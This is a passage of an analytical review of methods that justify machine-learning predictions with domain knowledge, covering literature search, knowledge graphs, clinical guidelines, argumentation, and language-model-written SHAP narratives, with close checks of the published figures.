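| | Nothing | Graphic | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 23.85% | 28.67% | 29.10% | 32.17% |
| Precision (share of bought stocks that rose) | 56.57% | 63.16% | 64.57% | 68.09% |
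| Recall (share of rising stocks that workers bought) | 15.51% | 23.27% | 22.71% | 26.59% |
| Agreement with the classifier | 85.22% | 81.93% | 83.98% | 81.31% |
| Workers said the information helped | 45.79% | 78.44% | 75.36% | 84.39% |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 2.54 | 3.17 | 3.21 | 3.38 |

Biran and McKeown conclude that their justifications significantly helped people judge whether predictions were correct. Accuracy rose significantly with any kind of explanation, but did not differ significantly between text and graphic. Adding the text to the graphic made a significant difference to accuracy, while adding the graphic to the text did not.

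None of the four conditions isolates the effect of the Wikipedia definitions. Workers who saw text saw the definitions together with the descriptions of roles, so the gain may have come entirely from the descriptions. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that domain knowledge helped the workers. Testing that would require comparing the text with a version that left out the definitions.

A harder problem is that all four accuracies are below the 50% that a coin toss would give. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine how many stocks rose. If A is accuracy, P precision and R recall, the share that rose is

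(1 − A) / (1 + R/P − 2R)

In the no-explanation condition, this gives 0.7615 / 0.964, or 79%, and the other three conditions also give 79%. The published percentages match whole numbers of stocks exactly if the scores cover 457 stocks, of which 361 rose. The experiment had 487 stocks, 30 more than that, and the agreement figures match whole numbers out of 487. Anyone who bought every stock would have scored 79%. The workers were cautious and bought between 22% and 31% of the stocks.

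| | Nothing | Graphic | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks bought, of 457 | 99 | 133 | 127 | 141 |
| Bought stocks that rose | 56 | 84 | 82 | 96 |
| Accuracy | 23.85% | 28.67% | 29.10% | 32.17% |
| Expected accuracy if workers had bought as many at random | 33.6% | 37.9% | 37.1% | 38.9% |

In such a market, anything that makes people more willing to buy improves their scores. Buying 141 stocks at random instead of 99 would have raised accuracy by 5.3 points, about two thirds of the 8.3-point gain between workers given nothing and workers given both. The rest came from better selection, but even the best-informed workers selected badly. Of the stocks they bought, only 68% rose, compared with 84% of those they avoided. Because share prices tend to move together, a single two-week period is closer to one test of the market than to 457 separate ones.

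The agreement figures are hard to reconcile with the other figures. Biran and McKeown give the classifier's accuracy as 58.5%. At that accuracy, it would have been right on about 267 of the 457 stocks. Workers who saw only the prediction disagreed with it 72 times, so they would have been right at least 195 times (43%), but they were right 109 times. The 58.5% may be from a different date, since it refers to the day after the training period.

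That would not settle everything, because Biran and McKeown also write that the classifier predicted slightly more rises than falls in the test period. Workers without an explanation bought 99 of the 457 stocks. Even if they also bought the other 30, and every disagreement with the classifier was a refusal to buy, the classifier could have predicted a rise for at most 201 of the 487, or 41%. At least one of the published figures must be wrong or misleadingly labeled. The method is still a useful design, but a developer cannot use these results to decide whether to adopt it.

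### Searching clinical trials

A clinical study can show whether patients with a certain feature fare better or worse, which a definition of the feature cannot. Doctors have become used to having software find such studies. The Miami Herald reported in 2026 that 45% of 1,000 physicians surveyed the year before used OpenEvidence, an AI app for medical questions. Doctors ask OpenEvidence their own questions, but software that explains a prediction has to derive the question from the model.

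*Clinical Evidence Engine* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a prototype that finds trial reports for this purpose. It uses PICO, a scheme that medical students learn for turning a messy case into a search, named after its four parts: population, intervention, comparison and outcome. In one example, the question is whether povidone iodine-alcohol (the intervention) changes the risk of infection (the outcome) compared with chlorhexidine-alcohol (the comparison) in adult intensive care patients who need a catheter in an artery (the population). Hou and colleagues entered the full question in PubMed, the standard database of medical papers, and got no results. Doctors can spare only two or three minutes for such a search, so they have little time to try other wordings.

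The scheme also covers prognosis, with a disease in place of the treatment. For the pneumonia patient, the question would be whether a history of asthma, compared with none, changes the risk of death among adults in hospital with pneumonia. The whole question can be built from the model, since the population is the one in its training data, the condition is the feature, and the outcome is what the model predicts. In the usual template, the question is whether the condition *increases* the risk, which already favours one answer.

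To match questions with studies, Hou and colleagues adapted Clinical BioBERT, a language model that other researchers had trained on biomedical papers and clinical notes. The adapted model takes a question and a study's abstract as input and estimates the probability that they match. It does this for every abstract in the collection and ranks them by probability. A second component marks the words in an abstract that describe the population, the treatments and the outcome, so that a doctor can compare them with the patient without reading the whole abstract.

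The data came from 4,991 abstracts of trials on heart disease, cancer and autism, in which medical experts and crowd workers had marked the PICO parts. The abstracts came without search questions, so Hou and colleagues made artificial ones by joining the marked phrases from each abstract. A question counted as a match when paired with its own abstract and as a mismatch when paired with a different one. They trained the model on 4,000 abstracts and tested it on the other 991. It classified 99.44% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 95.35% for the best keyword search.

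This test is much easier than a doctor's search because the artificial questions reuse the abstract's words, and most mismatches are obvious in a collection that ranges from heart disease to autism. Mismatches are harder to spot when a study covers the right disease but the wrong patients.

Half of the test pairs were matches, whereas almost every abstract in a real search is irrelevant. In the run that Hou and colleagues report in detail, the model accepted 24 of 3,964 mismatches, or 0.6%. At that rate, a search through all 4,991 abstracts would accept about 30 irrelevant ones along with the right one, and a search through a million would accept about 6,000. Whether a doctor sees the right study then depends on the ranking, which Hou and colleagues could not evaluate because no dataset recorded the correct order.

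The component that marks the PICO parts was less reliable. Its precision was 0.70, so about three in ten of the words it marked were wrong.

### A study that cannot confirm the diagnosis

Hou and colleagues illustrate the system with two invented scenarios. In one, doctors have decided to treat a man's prostate cancer with hormone therapy and wonder whether to add radiotherapy. The system's top result is a trial that compared the combination with hormone therapy alone.

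In the second scenario, a nurse practitioner is assessing a 15-month-old girl for autism. Two standard tests indicate it, but the girl is securely attached to her parents, which the nurse had not expected in an autistic child. A model that analyses home videos predicts a 54% chance of autism. The system automatically builds a search from the girl's records and the video data, including the terms "secure parental attachment" and "Autism Spectrum Disorder". The top result is a trial of a play-based programme for young children with autism. The system extracts from it the statement that such children's attachment behaviour is strikingly similar to that of typically developing children. Hou and colleagues write that this confirms the diagnosis.

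The study is a useful answer to the nurse's objection, but it does not support the diagnosis. If autistic and other children form equally secure attachments, a secure attachment is not evidence for or against autism, and the chance of autism stays at 54%. The search was also unlikely to find evidence against the diagnosis. The search terms included the diagnosis, so they favoured studies of children who already had it, and those studies alone cannot show how often the same behaviour occurs in children without autism.

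In the first scenario, doctors ask which treatment works better, which a randomised trial is designed to answer. Most questions about features can't be answered this way, because nobody can assign people at random to have asthma or to be 75. The relevant evidence comes mainly from studies that follow groups of patients over time. A collection of trial reports contains little of this evidence, although a trial report may include incidental information about how patients with some feature fared.

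### Putting studies next to a recommendation

Qian Yang of Cornell University, who also worked on the Clinical Evidence Engine, started from how doctors check one another's advice. For *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023), Yang and colleagues interviewed nine doctors and three clinical librarians, according to a university press release on Newswise. When doctors disagree about a case, they look up studies and consider how good each one is and how closely it fits the patient.

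The team built a prototype that does some of this work. It shows the patient's history and test results on one side of the screen and the AI's diagnosis or treatment suggestion on the other, followed by relevant studies with short summaries. The language model GPT-3 found the studies and wrote the summaries. The design includes evidence that a suggestion is sound and applies to the patient, as well as evidence against either, which makes it better suited to catching errors than a search for supporting evidence alone.

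In Healio's *Q&A* (2023), Yang said the prototypes covered neurology, psychiatry and palliative care. Clinicians in those fields found the evidence easy to understand and preferred it to an explanation of the AI's inner workings. Yang expected the tool to be particularly useful in hospitals without a librarian to search the literature. Emergency doctors would have less time to read studies and wanted one brief summary of all the evidence, which Yang called tricky to produce without leaving out critical nuances. The team also identified a risk that clinicians who rely on such a tool will lose skills.

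These interviews about a prototype recorded what clinicians preferred but did not measure whether they rejected more of the AI's wrong suggestions. When Healio asked whether physicians could weigh recommendations better with the system, Yang answered "I think so!" Yang explained that every AI system makes mistakes in some cases, and that knowing how an algorithm works rarely helps a doctor spot them, whereas doctors read and criticise clinical trials all the time.

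That argument is convincing for mistakes the literature can reveal, such as recommending a drug that trials have found useless for a condition. But suppose an AI recommends a good drug because someone typed a laboratory result with the decimal point in the wrong place. The studies will support the drug for patients who really have such a result, so a doctor who reads only the studies will find nothing wrong. The doctor would have to see that the recommendation depended on that value, which is information about the model. The prototype does display the test results, so an attentive doctor might notice the error anyway.

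In these designs, the literature does not influence the prediction. *RAM-EHR* (2024) instead describes a system that retrieves text from outside sources and uses it as an input, along with health records, to make predictions. A retrieved passage may therefore have contributed to the prediction. A developer would still have to test whether removing the passage changes the output, since a model can receive text and make little use of it.

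### The wrong patients

Even a large, careful study of asthma and death from pneumonia, found through a search, can give the wrong sign. Suppose that among 10,000 people with asthma, 100 go to hospital with pneumonia and 8 die. Among 10,000 people without asthma, 50 go to hospital with pneumonia and 6 die.

| | Deaths among all 10,000 people | Deaths among hospital patients |
|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 0.08% | 8% |
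| Without asthma | 0.06% | 12% |

A study of the general population that found asthma raises the risk of dying of pneumonia, and a study of hospital patients that found those with asthma are less likely to die of it, would both be correct. A search for asthma, pneumonia and death would match both studies, but only the second is relevant to a model trained on hospital patients.

Software that reduces studies to short statements hides this kind of difference. In *Quantitative Evidence Mining for Plausibility-Aware Biomedical AI*, Babaiha, Geissler and colleagues (2026) review such systems, including SemRep, which converts sentences into triples such as "drug treats disease". A triple leaves out the population, the comparison, the size of the effect, its uncertainty and where in the paper the evidence appears. Language models can extract more of this detail, but Babaiha and colleagues warn that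 the models may attach a number to the wrong outcome, confuse measurements from before and after treatment, or apply a result from a subgroup to everyone in the study.

They propose storing each finding with all of these details. They also advise against reducing its credibility to a single score, so that a reader can see, for instance, that a result is statistically strong but comes from a different kind of patient. The proposal is a research agenda, and nobody has yet tested it from end to end.

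Doctors seem to care how well the evidence matches their patient. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024), clinicians chose treatments using both trial results and a model's predictions. They were most confident when both sources represented the patient well and pointed to the same outcome. If an explanation cites a study without describing its population, doctors can't tell from the explanation how well the study represents their patient.

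### Searches that find only support

Some researchers search the literature to confirm what a model has learned. *Trustworthy Chronic Disease Risk Prediction For Self-Directed Preventive Care* (2025) describes models that predict several diseases. The researchers used SHAP to find the three most influential factors for each disease, then aimed to verify from the medical literature that these factors correlate strongly with it. Such a check would reveal a factor that no study mentions. But a search for confirming studies will miss those that found no correlation, and a strong correlation in the literature may be in the opposite direction to the one the model learned.

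Journals make the problem worse because they are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect than one that finds none. Suppose researchers run 100 studies, each testing a different feature that has no bearing on a disease. By the usual standard of statistical significance, about five of the features will appear to matter by chance. If journals publish those five studies and 19 of the other 95, a search for features that matter will return only the five false findings. A developer could accurately cite any of them next to a prediction.

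A fairer search looks for studies of whether a feature changes the outcome, without specifying a direction, and uses inclusion criteria set in advance. The software then reports how many studies found an effect in each direction and how many found none. Readers learn much more about the evidence from "two of nine studies found a lower risk" than from a link to one of those two. This approach cannot recover unpublished studies, but it stops the software from choosing among published ones by their results.

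*GUIDE* (2026), a system for producing clinical guidelines, applies some of this discipline. A language model breaks each clinical question into its PICO parts, and experts refine the resulting protocol before any search begins. Two different language models then write their own search terms for the databases PubMed and Scopus. Each model separately decides which studies meet the criteria, and a person steps in under conditions set beforehand. The two models may still make the same mistakes, but fixing the criteria first makes it harder to reject a study because of its findings.

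That is far too slow for a doctor with two minutes, but an explanation system doesn't need a new search for every patient. The readable pneumonia model had 46 features. A developer could search carefully once for each feature before the hospital starts using the model, much as Biran and McKeown scanned Wikipedia once per model. A lung specialist could then remove studies of the wrong patients and note when each remaining reason stops applying. The software would only have to look up the reviewed reason for each feature and check that its direction agrees with the feature's effect on the prediction.

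## Finding reasons in knowledge bases and expert rules

A developer can store reasons as separate facts that a program can search and combine, rather than as text. A knowledge graph holds facts in this form. *Uncertainty Management in the Construction of Knowledge Graphs* (2024) describes it as a graph of data about the real world, in which nodes stand for things and edges for relations between them. For example, an edge labelled "raises the risk of" might lead from a node for smoking to a node for pneumonia.

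An ontology supplies a knowledge graph's vocabulary by listing the kinds of things that can exist, such as drugs and diseases, and the relations they can have, such as a drug treating a disease. The knowledge graph adds statements about individual things, according to *From Metadata to Meaning* (2026). *Knowledge Graphs* (2020) reviews several competing definitions of a knowledge graph, including one that requires software to derive new facts from the stored ones.

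A knowledge graph can also describe a model. *An Incremental Knowledge-Graph Learner Digital Twin for Evidence-Grounded Early Warning* (2026) presents a graph that links a warning about a student, through the feature attributions, to the raw records of a learning platform. A teacher could use it to find a wrong record, but not to learn why that kind of record should predict failure.

### From a feature to a sentence

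To find a domain justification in a knowledge graph, software first matches the feature and the outcome to entries in the graph. Asthma is easy to match, but "high blood urea" might match a laboratory test, a molecule or a kidney disease. "Death from pneumonia" may have no entry, so the software has to use "pneumonia" instead. Any reason it then finds will be about catching pneumonia, even though the model predicts death from it.

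The software next looks for a path, a chain of relations that joins the two entries. *Finding Complex Biological Relationships in Recent PubMed Articles Using Bio-LDA* (2011) describes a method that finds the shortest path, of length L, and then collects every path shorter than (1 + β)L, where β is a number the developer chooses. For example, if each relation counts as one step and the shortest path has two steps, setting β to 1 means the search also returns three-step paths.

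There may be far too many paths to show. In Hetionet, a public graph of biology and medicine, more than 100,000 paths of a single type can connect a drug and a disease, according to *Generating Drug Repurposing Hypotheses through the Combination of Disease-Specific Hypergraphs* (2023). When a pair has more than 10,000 paths in total, the method in that paper keeps the top-ranked 10% of each type. The ranking matters because *Implications of Topological Imbalance for Representation Learning on Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (2021) shows that a few entries in Hetionet have very many links. A path through one of these entries is weak evidence, since such paths can reach almost anything.

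Finally, the software puts the path into words, usually with a template for each relation. Suppose a path leads from asthma to a drug that treats it, and from the drug to pneumonia, which the graph lists as a side effect. The sentence "Asthma patients take a drug that can cause pneumonia" would sound plausible next to the prediction for the 75-year-old patient. But it suggests that asthma raises the risk, while the model lowered the risk for asthma. Like the selection of Wikipedia sentences, the search for paths ignores the direction of the effect.

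### Why finding a link may mean little

Hetionet combines 29 public data sources into about 47,000 entries and 2.2 million links, so the average entry has more than 90 links. The entries are of 11 kinds, such as genes, diseases and side effects, which can form 66 pairs. *Systematic integration of biomedical knowledge prioritizes drugs for repurposing* reports that only 11 of these pairs are directly related, but paths of two steps connect 50 of them and paths of three steps connect all 66. A search that allows three or four steps will very often find a path between two entries, though not every gene has a path to every disease.

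As with medical reasons for a prediction, finding a match in a knowledge base is weak evidence that a pair is related if the search finds matches almost as often for unrelated pairs. This illustration assumes that half of the pairs a developer looks up are truly related.

| | Loose search | Strict search |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a link for related pairs | 95% | 50% |
| Finds a link for unrelated pairs | 60% | 5% |
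| Chance that a pair is related if the search finds a link | 61% | 91% |
| Chance that a pair is related if it finds none | 11% | 34% |

If half of the pairs are related, a hit in the loose search raises the chance that a pair is related only from 50% to 61%, which is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60). A hit in the strict search raises it to 91%, which is 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.05). If only one pair in ten is related, a hit raises the chance to 15% in the loose search and 53% in the strict one.

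The loose search is more informative when it finds no link, because it rarely misses a true relation. But an explanation system normally shows readers only the links it finds. The strict search leaves half of the related features without a reason, so a developer who wants to fill those gaps will be tempted to loosen it.

One way to make a search strict is to build a small graph that contains only checked claims. *Integrating Knowledge Graphs and Bayesian Networks* (2025) describes a hand-built graph of risk factors for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Each "risk relationship" connects exactly one risk factor to one risk and has a weight for the factor's relative influence. The graph also has entries for evidence and publications, so a reader can trace a claim to its source. Building such a graph takes far more work than downloading a general-purpose one.

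### Bands, airlines and the quality of living

Some systems use public knowledge graphs to suggest explanations for patterns in data. *Generating Possible Interpretations for Statistics from Linked Open Data* (Paulheim, 2012) introduced Explain-a-LOD, which takes a table of scores, such as the quality of living in different cities, and looks for facts that correlate with high or low scores. The facts come from linked open data, public databases whose entries link to one another across the web. The prototype used DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia.

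The program matches each city to its DBpedia entry and turns the entry's data into features, such as the city's population, its categories and the number of companies with headquarters there. It drops features that have the same value almost everywhere or are almost always missing. It then looks for features that correlate with the score, and a rule learner searches for useful combinations of them. Templates turn the results into sentences such as "In cities of type European Capitals, the quality of living is high".

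DBpedia supplied more than 52,000 features for 218 cities before filtering. Even if none of them were related to the quality of living, about 2,600 would pass a significance test at the usual 5% level by chance.

Paulheim asked 18 students and researchers to rate the plausibility of 75 of the program's hypotheses from 1 to 5. Some hypotheses were about the quality of living in cities, and others were about corruption in countries.

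| Hypothesis | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The least developed countries have high corruption | 4.3 |
| Countries in Africa have high corruption | 4.0 |
| Cities where many events take place have a high quality of living | 3.9 |
| Countries with a calling code above 221 have high corruption | 1.7 |
| Cities that are home to at least 18 bands and the headquarters of at most one airline founded in 2000 have a high quality of living | 1.5 |
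| Countries with many mountains have low corruption | 1.4 |
| Countries without a music group that disbanded in 2008 have high corruption | 1.3 |

Most calling codes above 221 in the data belong to African countries, so the hypotheses about calling codes and about Africa cover many of the same countries. Neither identifies a cause of corruption. Participants found one much more plausible than the other, probably because it sounded like something they had heard before.

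Plausibility was also a poor guide to how well a hypothesis fitted the data. The rule about bands and airlines was 98.0% accurate. A simpler rule, that cities where at least 33 artists and bands originated have a high quality of living, was 88.6% accurate but was rated 2.7. Among the hypotheses for the corruption data, the one about the least developed countries had the highest rating and the weakest correlation.

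The participants found the hypotheses surprising but not very trustworthy, and Paulheim concludes that a person always has to judge them. Many of the hypotheses involve bands because DBpedia is biased toward popular culture. A demonstration of the tool was titled *Nobody wants to live in a cold city where no music has been recorded*. The program also cannot determine whether companies reduce corruption or choose countries that have little of it.

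### Explaining a group by what its members share

*Dedalo* (Tiddi, d'Aquin and Motta, 2014) takes groups of items that another program has formed and searches for a fact that most members of a group share and most outsiders lack. It starts from the items' entries and follows relations outwards through linked databases. Each hypothesis is a path of relations and the value at its end, such as having worked on a project led by a particular person.

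Dedalo can't follow every path, so after each round it picks the most promising one to extend. Tiddi and colleagues compared seven ways of picking and got the best results with entropy, a measure that favours paths with varied end values. Variety matters because a path that leads every researcher to the same institute can't separate one group from another.

Dedalo scores each hypothesis h with the formula

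score(h) = (m / N) × (g / m − G / N)

where N is the number of items, G the number in the group, m the number that fit the hypothesis, and g the number that fit it and belong to the group. The second bracket compares the group's share of the matching items with its share of all items. In one test, a group contained 22 of a department's 92 researchers, so a hypothesis that fitted exactly those 22 would have scored 18.2%.

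The researchers had been grouped by who wrote papers with whom. Dedalo first found that members of this group worked on the Semantic Web, an explanation that scored 7.6%. Searching further, it found that they had worked on projects whose leader also belonged to the SmartProducts project, which raised the score to 12.8%. Tiddi and colleagues value the second explanation because only someone who knew the department well could have given it. But a shared research topic is a good reason for people to write papers together, whereas the SmartProducts connection mainly identifies the group more accurately.

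Something similar happened with library books borrowed by music technology students. The hypothesis that the books were about sound recording scored 0.2%. A path through the Library of Congress catalogue led to the much vaguer hypothesis that their topics came under physical science, which scored 0.5%. Both were weak, since a perfect hypothesis for this group would have scored 4.6%, but most people would still find the first more helpful.

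Searches also miss real explanations when databases are not connected. Tiddi and colleagues found that many students from the East Midlands enrolled in health and social care, while regions around London supplied students of law and business. They believed public data contained economic and demographic facts that could explain this, but Dedalo had no links to follow between the relevant databases.

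Later work has improved the final step, turning a result into words. In *Explaining commonalities of clusters of RDF resources in natural language*, Colucci, Donini and Di Sciascio (2024) compute what up to 80 linked-data entries have in common and generate a sentence describing it.

### Guideline text for a diabetes prediction

Medical guidelines are a more authoritative source because experts have already weighed the evidence behind them. *Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models* (Chari, Acharya and colleagues, 2023) links guidelines to a model that predicts whether someone newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes will develop chronic kidney disease within a year. The model uses the patient's age group, sex and diagnoses, and SHAP identifies the features that influenced the prediction.

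A template turns each of these features into a question. A language model then searches 2,379 sentences from the American Diabetes Association's 2021 guidelines for the answer. Chari and colleagues also used two medical vocabularies to improve the search. MetaMap identifies whether a phrase names a disease, a drug or something else, which helps remove answers about the wrong kind of thing. SNOMED CT arranges diseases in a tree, so the software can accept advice about a broader disease when the guidelines don't mention the specific one.

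On 71 questions about diseases, the best-performing language model put a relevant sentence first about 47% of the time, with or without the vocabularies. The vocabularies raised the share of relevant sentences among its top five from 38% to 42%. The model did much better on six questions about diabetes drugs, putting a relevant sentence first about 90% of the time, perhaps because the guidelines mention drugs by name. One researcher labelled the correct answers, and a medical expert on the team checked some of them.

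Even a relevant sentence may not explain the prediction. For a patient whose high blood pressure had raised the predicted risk of kidney disease, the question was "What can be done for Essential Hypertension?" and the answer was that doctors should set each patient's blood pressure target individually. This is useful advice, but it does not explain why high blood pressure would lead to kidney disease.

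Four clinicians tried a prototype in individual sessions, each looking at three patients from a set of 20 typical high-risk cases. All four saw value in connecting the predicted risk to the patient's other conditions and to the guidelines. Their questions also pointed to missing information, including how a skull fracture could raise the risk of kidney disease, how respiratory disorders were related to it, which risk factors clinicians could change, and whether any of the patient's drugs might harm the kidneys.

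Chari and colleagues write that the guidelines do not cover some of the factors the model picked up. They suggest that these factors may matter only for kidney disease or may not be well enough known to appear in guidelines. The model may instead have learned a proxy or a chance pattern. A fracture, for instance, could mark patients who had more tests. In that case, it would be better to leave the reason blank than to show a loosely related sentence.

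The researchers recorded what clinicians found useful during the sessions and sorted the comments into themes themselves. They did not measure whether the guideline text helped anyone recognise a wrong prediction.

### Arguing from similar cases

Lawyers often justify a decision by citing a precedent and arguing that the new case is at least as strong. *Justifying Black-Box Predictions with Domain Knowledge* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2025) extends a method that justifies a classifier's predictions in this way when there are two possible outcomes. The method needs a collection of past cases with known outcomes and, for each feature, a statement of which outcome higher values favour. It does not use any information about the classifier's internal workings.

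The software then simulates a debate between a proponent and an opponent of the prediction. The proponent cites a precedent, a past case that had the predicted outcome and differs as little as possible from the new case in ways that matter. The opponent can cite a case with the other outcome, or point out features on which the new case is weaker than the precedent. The proponent may reply that the new case is stronger on other features, which make up for the weaker ones. When the opponent has no moves left, the proponent's winning line of argument becomes the justification for the prediction.

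In one example, a classifier predicts that an incident was terrorism. The precedent is a terrorist attack with five casualties and a simple weapon. The new incident has ten casualties and a sophisticated weapon. The sophisticated weapon counts against terrorism here, but the proponent replies that the higher number of casualties makes up for it.

Domain knowledge determines whether one set of features outweighs another. Peters and colleagues represent this knowledge as preferences that apply under certain conditions. For example, casualties might outweigh the weapon only if there are at least four casualties. An exception could block this preference if the weapon is extremely sophisticated, and a further exception could restore it if there are 30 or more casualties.

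In Toulmin's terms, the preference is a warrant and the exception is a rebuttal. For the pneumonia patient, someone defending the prediction "survives" might argue that asthma compensates for high blood urea. A lung specialist could add an exception for patients treated at home. Few of the other systems in this section have a natural place for such a warning.

However, the method can justify any prediction, including a wrong one. If no feature compensates for a difference, the proponent may make an "empty" compensation move, in effect claiming that the difference does not matter. Peters and colleagues call this "somewhat unsatisfactory but necessary". Marking these moves clearly would show readers which differences the proponent had dismissed without a reason.

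Experts can write the preferences themselves, but Peters and colleagues also propose deriving them from data. A program called RIPPER learns simple if-then rules from the past cases. For the cases that satisfy a rule, the software squares each feature's SHAP values from the original classifier, averages them over the cases and adds up the averages for each set of features. It records a preference for set 1 over set 2 if

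(I₁ − I₂) / I₂ > δ

where I₁ and I₂ are the two totals and δ is a threshold. A separate check blocks the preference if features in the stronger set correlate too closely, since their importance may overlap.

They tried this on the Global Terrorism Database, with a classifier that predicts whether an incident was a suicide attack. One resulting preference was that the number of attackers killed and the year together outweigh the number of people wounded and the ransom amount. The totals for the two pairs were 5.85 and 0.34, so the left side of the formula is about 16, which is above the highest threshold they tried, 5.

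This preference reflects what the classifier relied on, so it is closer to a model description than to outside knowledge. If the classifier had learned a misleading pattern, the procedure would turn that pattern into a preference and then use it to justify the classifier's predictions. An expert has to review the preferences before they can count as domain knowledge, which is a large task because the experiment produced 56 rules and allowed for up to 115,192 distinct preferences. Peters and colleagues think experts could realistically inspect the rules and the strongest preferences, but not every preference.

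The evaluation measured how the thresholds affected the number of preferences and the number of features in each. It did not test whether the preferences were true or whether the resulting arguments helped anyone.

### Knowledge that changes the explanation

The systems described so far add knowledge after the software has chosen what to report about the model. In *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations*, Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2022) instead use knowledge to make that choice. Their method produces counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the inputs that would have changed the prediction.

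For a patient at risk of diabetes, the smallest such change might be to lower blood sugar by 0.5 grams per litre and eat 50 grams more carbohydrate. Jeyasothy and colleagues imagine a patient who thinks in terms of exercise and weight, and who would understand "run 30 minutes longer and lose 2 kg" better. Their method therefore looks for the counterfactual e that minimises

cost(e) = ‖x − e‖² + λ ‖x − e‖²_unfamiliar

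where x is the original case. The first term is the squared distance between the two cases over all features. The second counts only features the user does not know, and λ sets how heavily to penalise changes to them. Suppose one counterfactual changes an unfamiliar feature by 1 unit and another changes a familiar feature by 1.5 units. Their costs are 1 + λ and 2.25, so the method chooses the familiar one if λ is greater than 1.25.

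Both counterfactuals would be faithful, since either change would alter the model's output. The user's knowledge affects only which one appears and doesn't explain why exercise would prevent diabetes. The method may also favour other features over the one that matters most to the model, if the user has never heard of it. Jeyasothy and colleagues recognise that some users instead want an explanation that teaches them something new, and their general framework allows for that too.

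In tests on three standard datasets, the method kept most changes to familiar features with a modest increase in distance. On breast cancer data, the average squared change in unfamiliar features fell from 7.27 to 1.25, while the total rose from 8.82 to 10.74. Allowing changes only to familiar features raised the total to 22.42 and left 11% of cases without any counterfactual. The tests involved no real users, and the "familiar" features were those that appeared in a small decision tree trained on the same data.

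### Knowledge built into the model

Developers can also put domain knowledge into the model that makes the prediction. *Semantic Reasoning in Medicine* (2026) reviews medical systems that do this with knowledge graphs, including one that uses a network of drug interactions to predict effective drug combinations. In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge* (2020), Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues instead trained a neural network called JOEL to predict an expert's reasons along with the decision.

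JOEL is a neural network that detects fraudulent payments. One layer predicts concepts that fraud analysts use, such as "suspicious email" or "good customer history", and passes its output to the layer that predicts fraud. Training penalises errors in both the concepts and the decision. The predicted concepts are shown to the analyst as the explanation.

Such training requires examples labelled with concepts, but the team's 9.3 million transactions were labelled only as fraudulent or not. They obtained concept labels from an older system of expert rules, which they linked to concepts with help from specialists, making about 300 links. For example, a rule that detected that a user had tried several cards in the past week implied "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment".

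This design ties the explanation more closely to the computation than searching for reasons afterwards does, because the decision depends on the layer that predicts the concepts. Balayan and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee the network uses a concept the way an analyst would. The concept layer also had 32 units, while the results cover only 12 concepts, so it may pass on information that none of the concepts describes.

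The network reproduced the labels from the rules quite well. Given one transaction with a concept and one without, it scored the one with the concept higher 84% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Three fraud analysts then labelled 1,561 transactions by hand. Against their labels, the average was only 54%, which suggests that the network had learned more about when the old rules would fire than about what analysts would notice.

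Further training on 1,000 of the analysts' examples raised the average to 61% on the remaining 561. "Suspicious items" rose from 29% to 71%, but four concepts stayed below 50%, possibly because the analysts understood them differently. "Good customer history" fell from 43% to 33%, which means the network tended to score it higher for customers the analysts had not marked as having one.

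## Having a language model write the reasons

A search of a knowledge base often finds nothing about a feature, or finds only an irrelevant sentence. A language model will nearly always produce a fluent reason from general knowledge it learned in training, but usually without a source. Many developers therefore skip the search and have the model turn a table of SHAP values into a narrative, a short prose explanation of the prediction.

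### From a SHAP table to a paragraph

A model makes a prediction, software computes the SHAP values, a program puts the largest ones into a prompt, and a language model turns the prompt into a narrative. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) describes a typical prompt. It begins with the purpose of the explanation, a summary of how SHAP works and a description of the data. A table then lists the four features with the largest absolute SHAP values, giving each feature's name, SHAP value, value in this case, average value and meaning. The predicted probability and some rules follow the table. The narrative should have about ten sentences and make clear how important each feature was and whether it raised or lowered the prediction.

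Another rule requires the language model to suggest briefly why each feature could have had its effect, which the table doesn't show. In one example, a model predicts whether a football team will win a Man of the Match award. The table shows that the team made 8 attempts on goal, that the average was 12.3, and that the low number reduced its chances. The language model added that more attempts generally suggest a more aggressive and dominant performance. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such a statement an assumption, meaning general knowledge that nobody can check against the SHAP values. They also give the example that fouls reduce a team's chances because people dislike aggressive play. Both explanations may be right even though aggression helps a team in the first and hurts it in the second, since shooting often and fouling often are different things, but the table contains no evidence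 for either.

These additions are intentional. Van den Bulck and colleagues distinguish narratives from earlier texts that only restated the scores, partly because narratives use cause and effect to connect features to the decision.

### One narrative, sentence by sentence

For the pneumonia patient, the table would list asthma first, with a SHAP value of −0.63, then age and blood urea. The narrative below is invented but follows the usual style.

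| Sentence | What the prompt supplied | What the language model added |
|---|---|---|
| The model puts this patient's risk of death at 16.4%. | The whole sentence | Nothing |
| Asthma had the largest effect and lowered the risk, probably because patients with asthma already take inhaled steroids, which calm the lungs. | The size and direction of the effect | The steroids and what they do |
| The patient is 75, well above the average of 60, and this raised the risk because immunity weakens with age. | Both ages and the direction | The claim about immunity |
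| High blood urea also raised the risk, a sign that the kidneys are struggling. | The urea result and the direction | A diagnosis |
| Overall, the patient's well-treated asthma partly makes up for old age and poor kidney function. | The directions of the three effects | Two supposed facts about this patient |

The claim about immunity is standard medicine, while the one about steroids is a guess. Both follow the word "because" and neither has a source, so a reader cannot tell which is the guess. The diagnosis may be wrong, since dehydration can also raise blood urea.

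The last sentence is the most misleading. It drops the word "probably" and turns a guess about patients with asthma in general into a statement about this one. A clinician might assume that somebody had reviewed the patient's treatment. Yet comparing the narrative with the SHAP table would reveal no error, because the features, their order, their values and their directions all match.

The narrative also leaves out the pneumonia project doctors' explanation, which was faster and more intensive care. A language model might well include it, because the case is famous and is probably in its training data. An unusual admission policy at one hospital is much less likely to be there. The developer could describe such a policy in the prompt, but only after someone recognised that it mattered.

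### How much the writer may add

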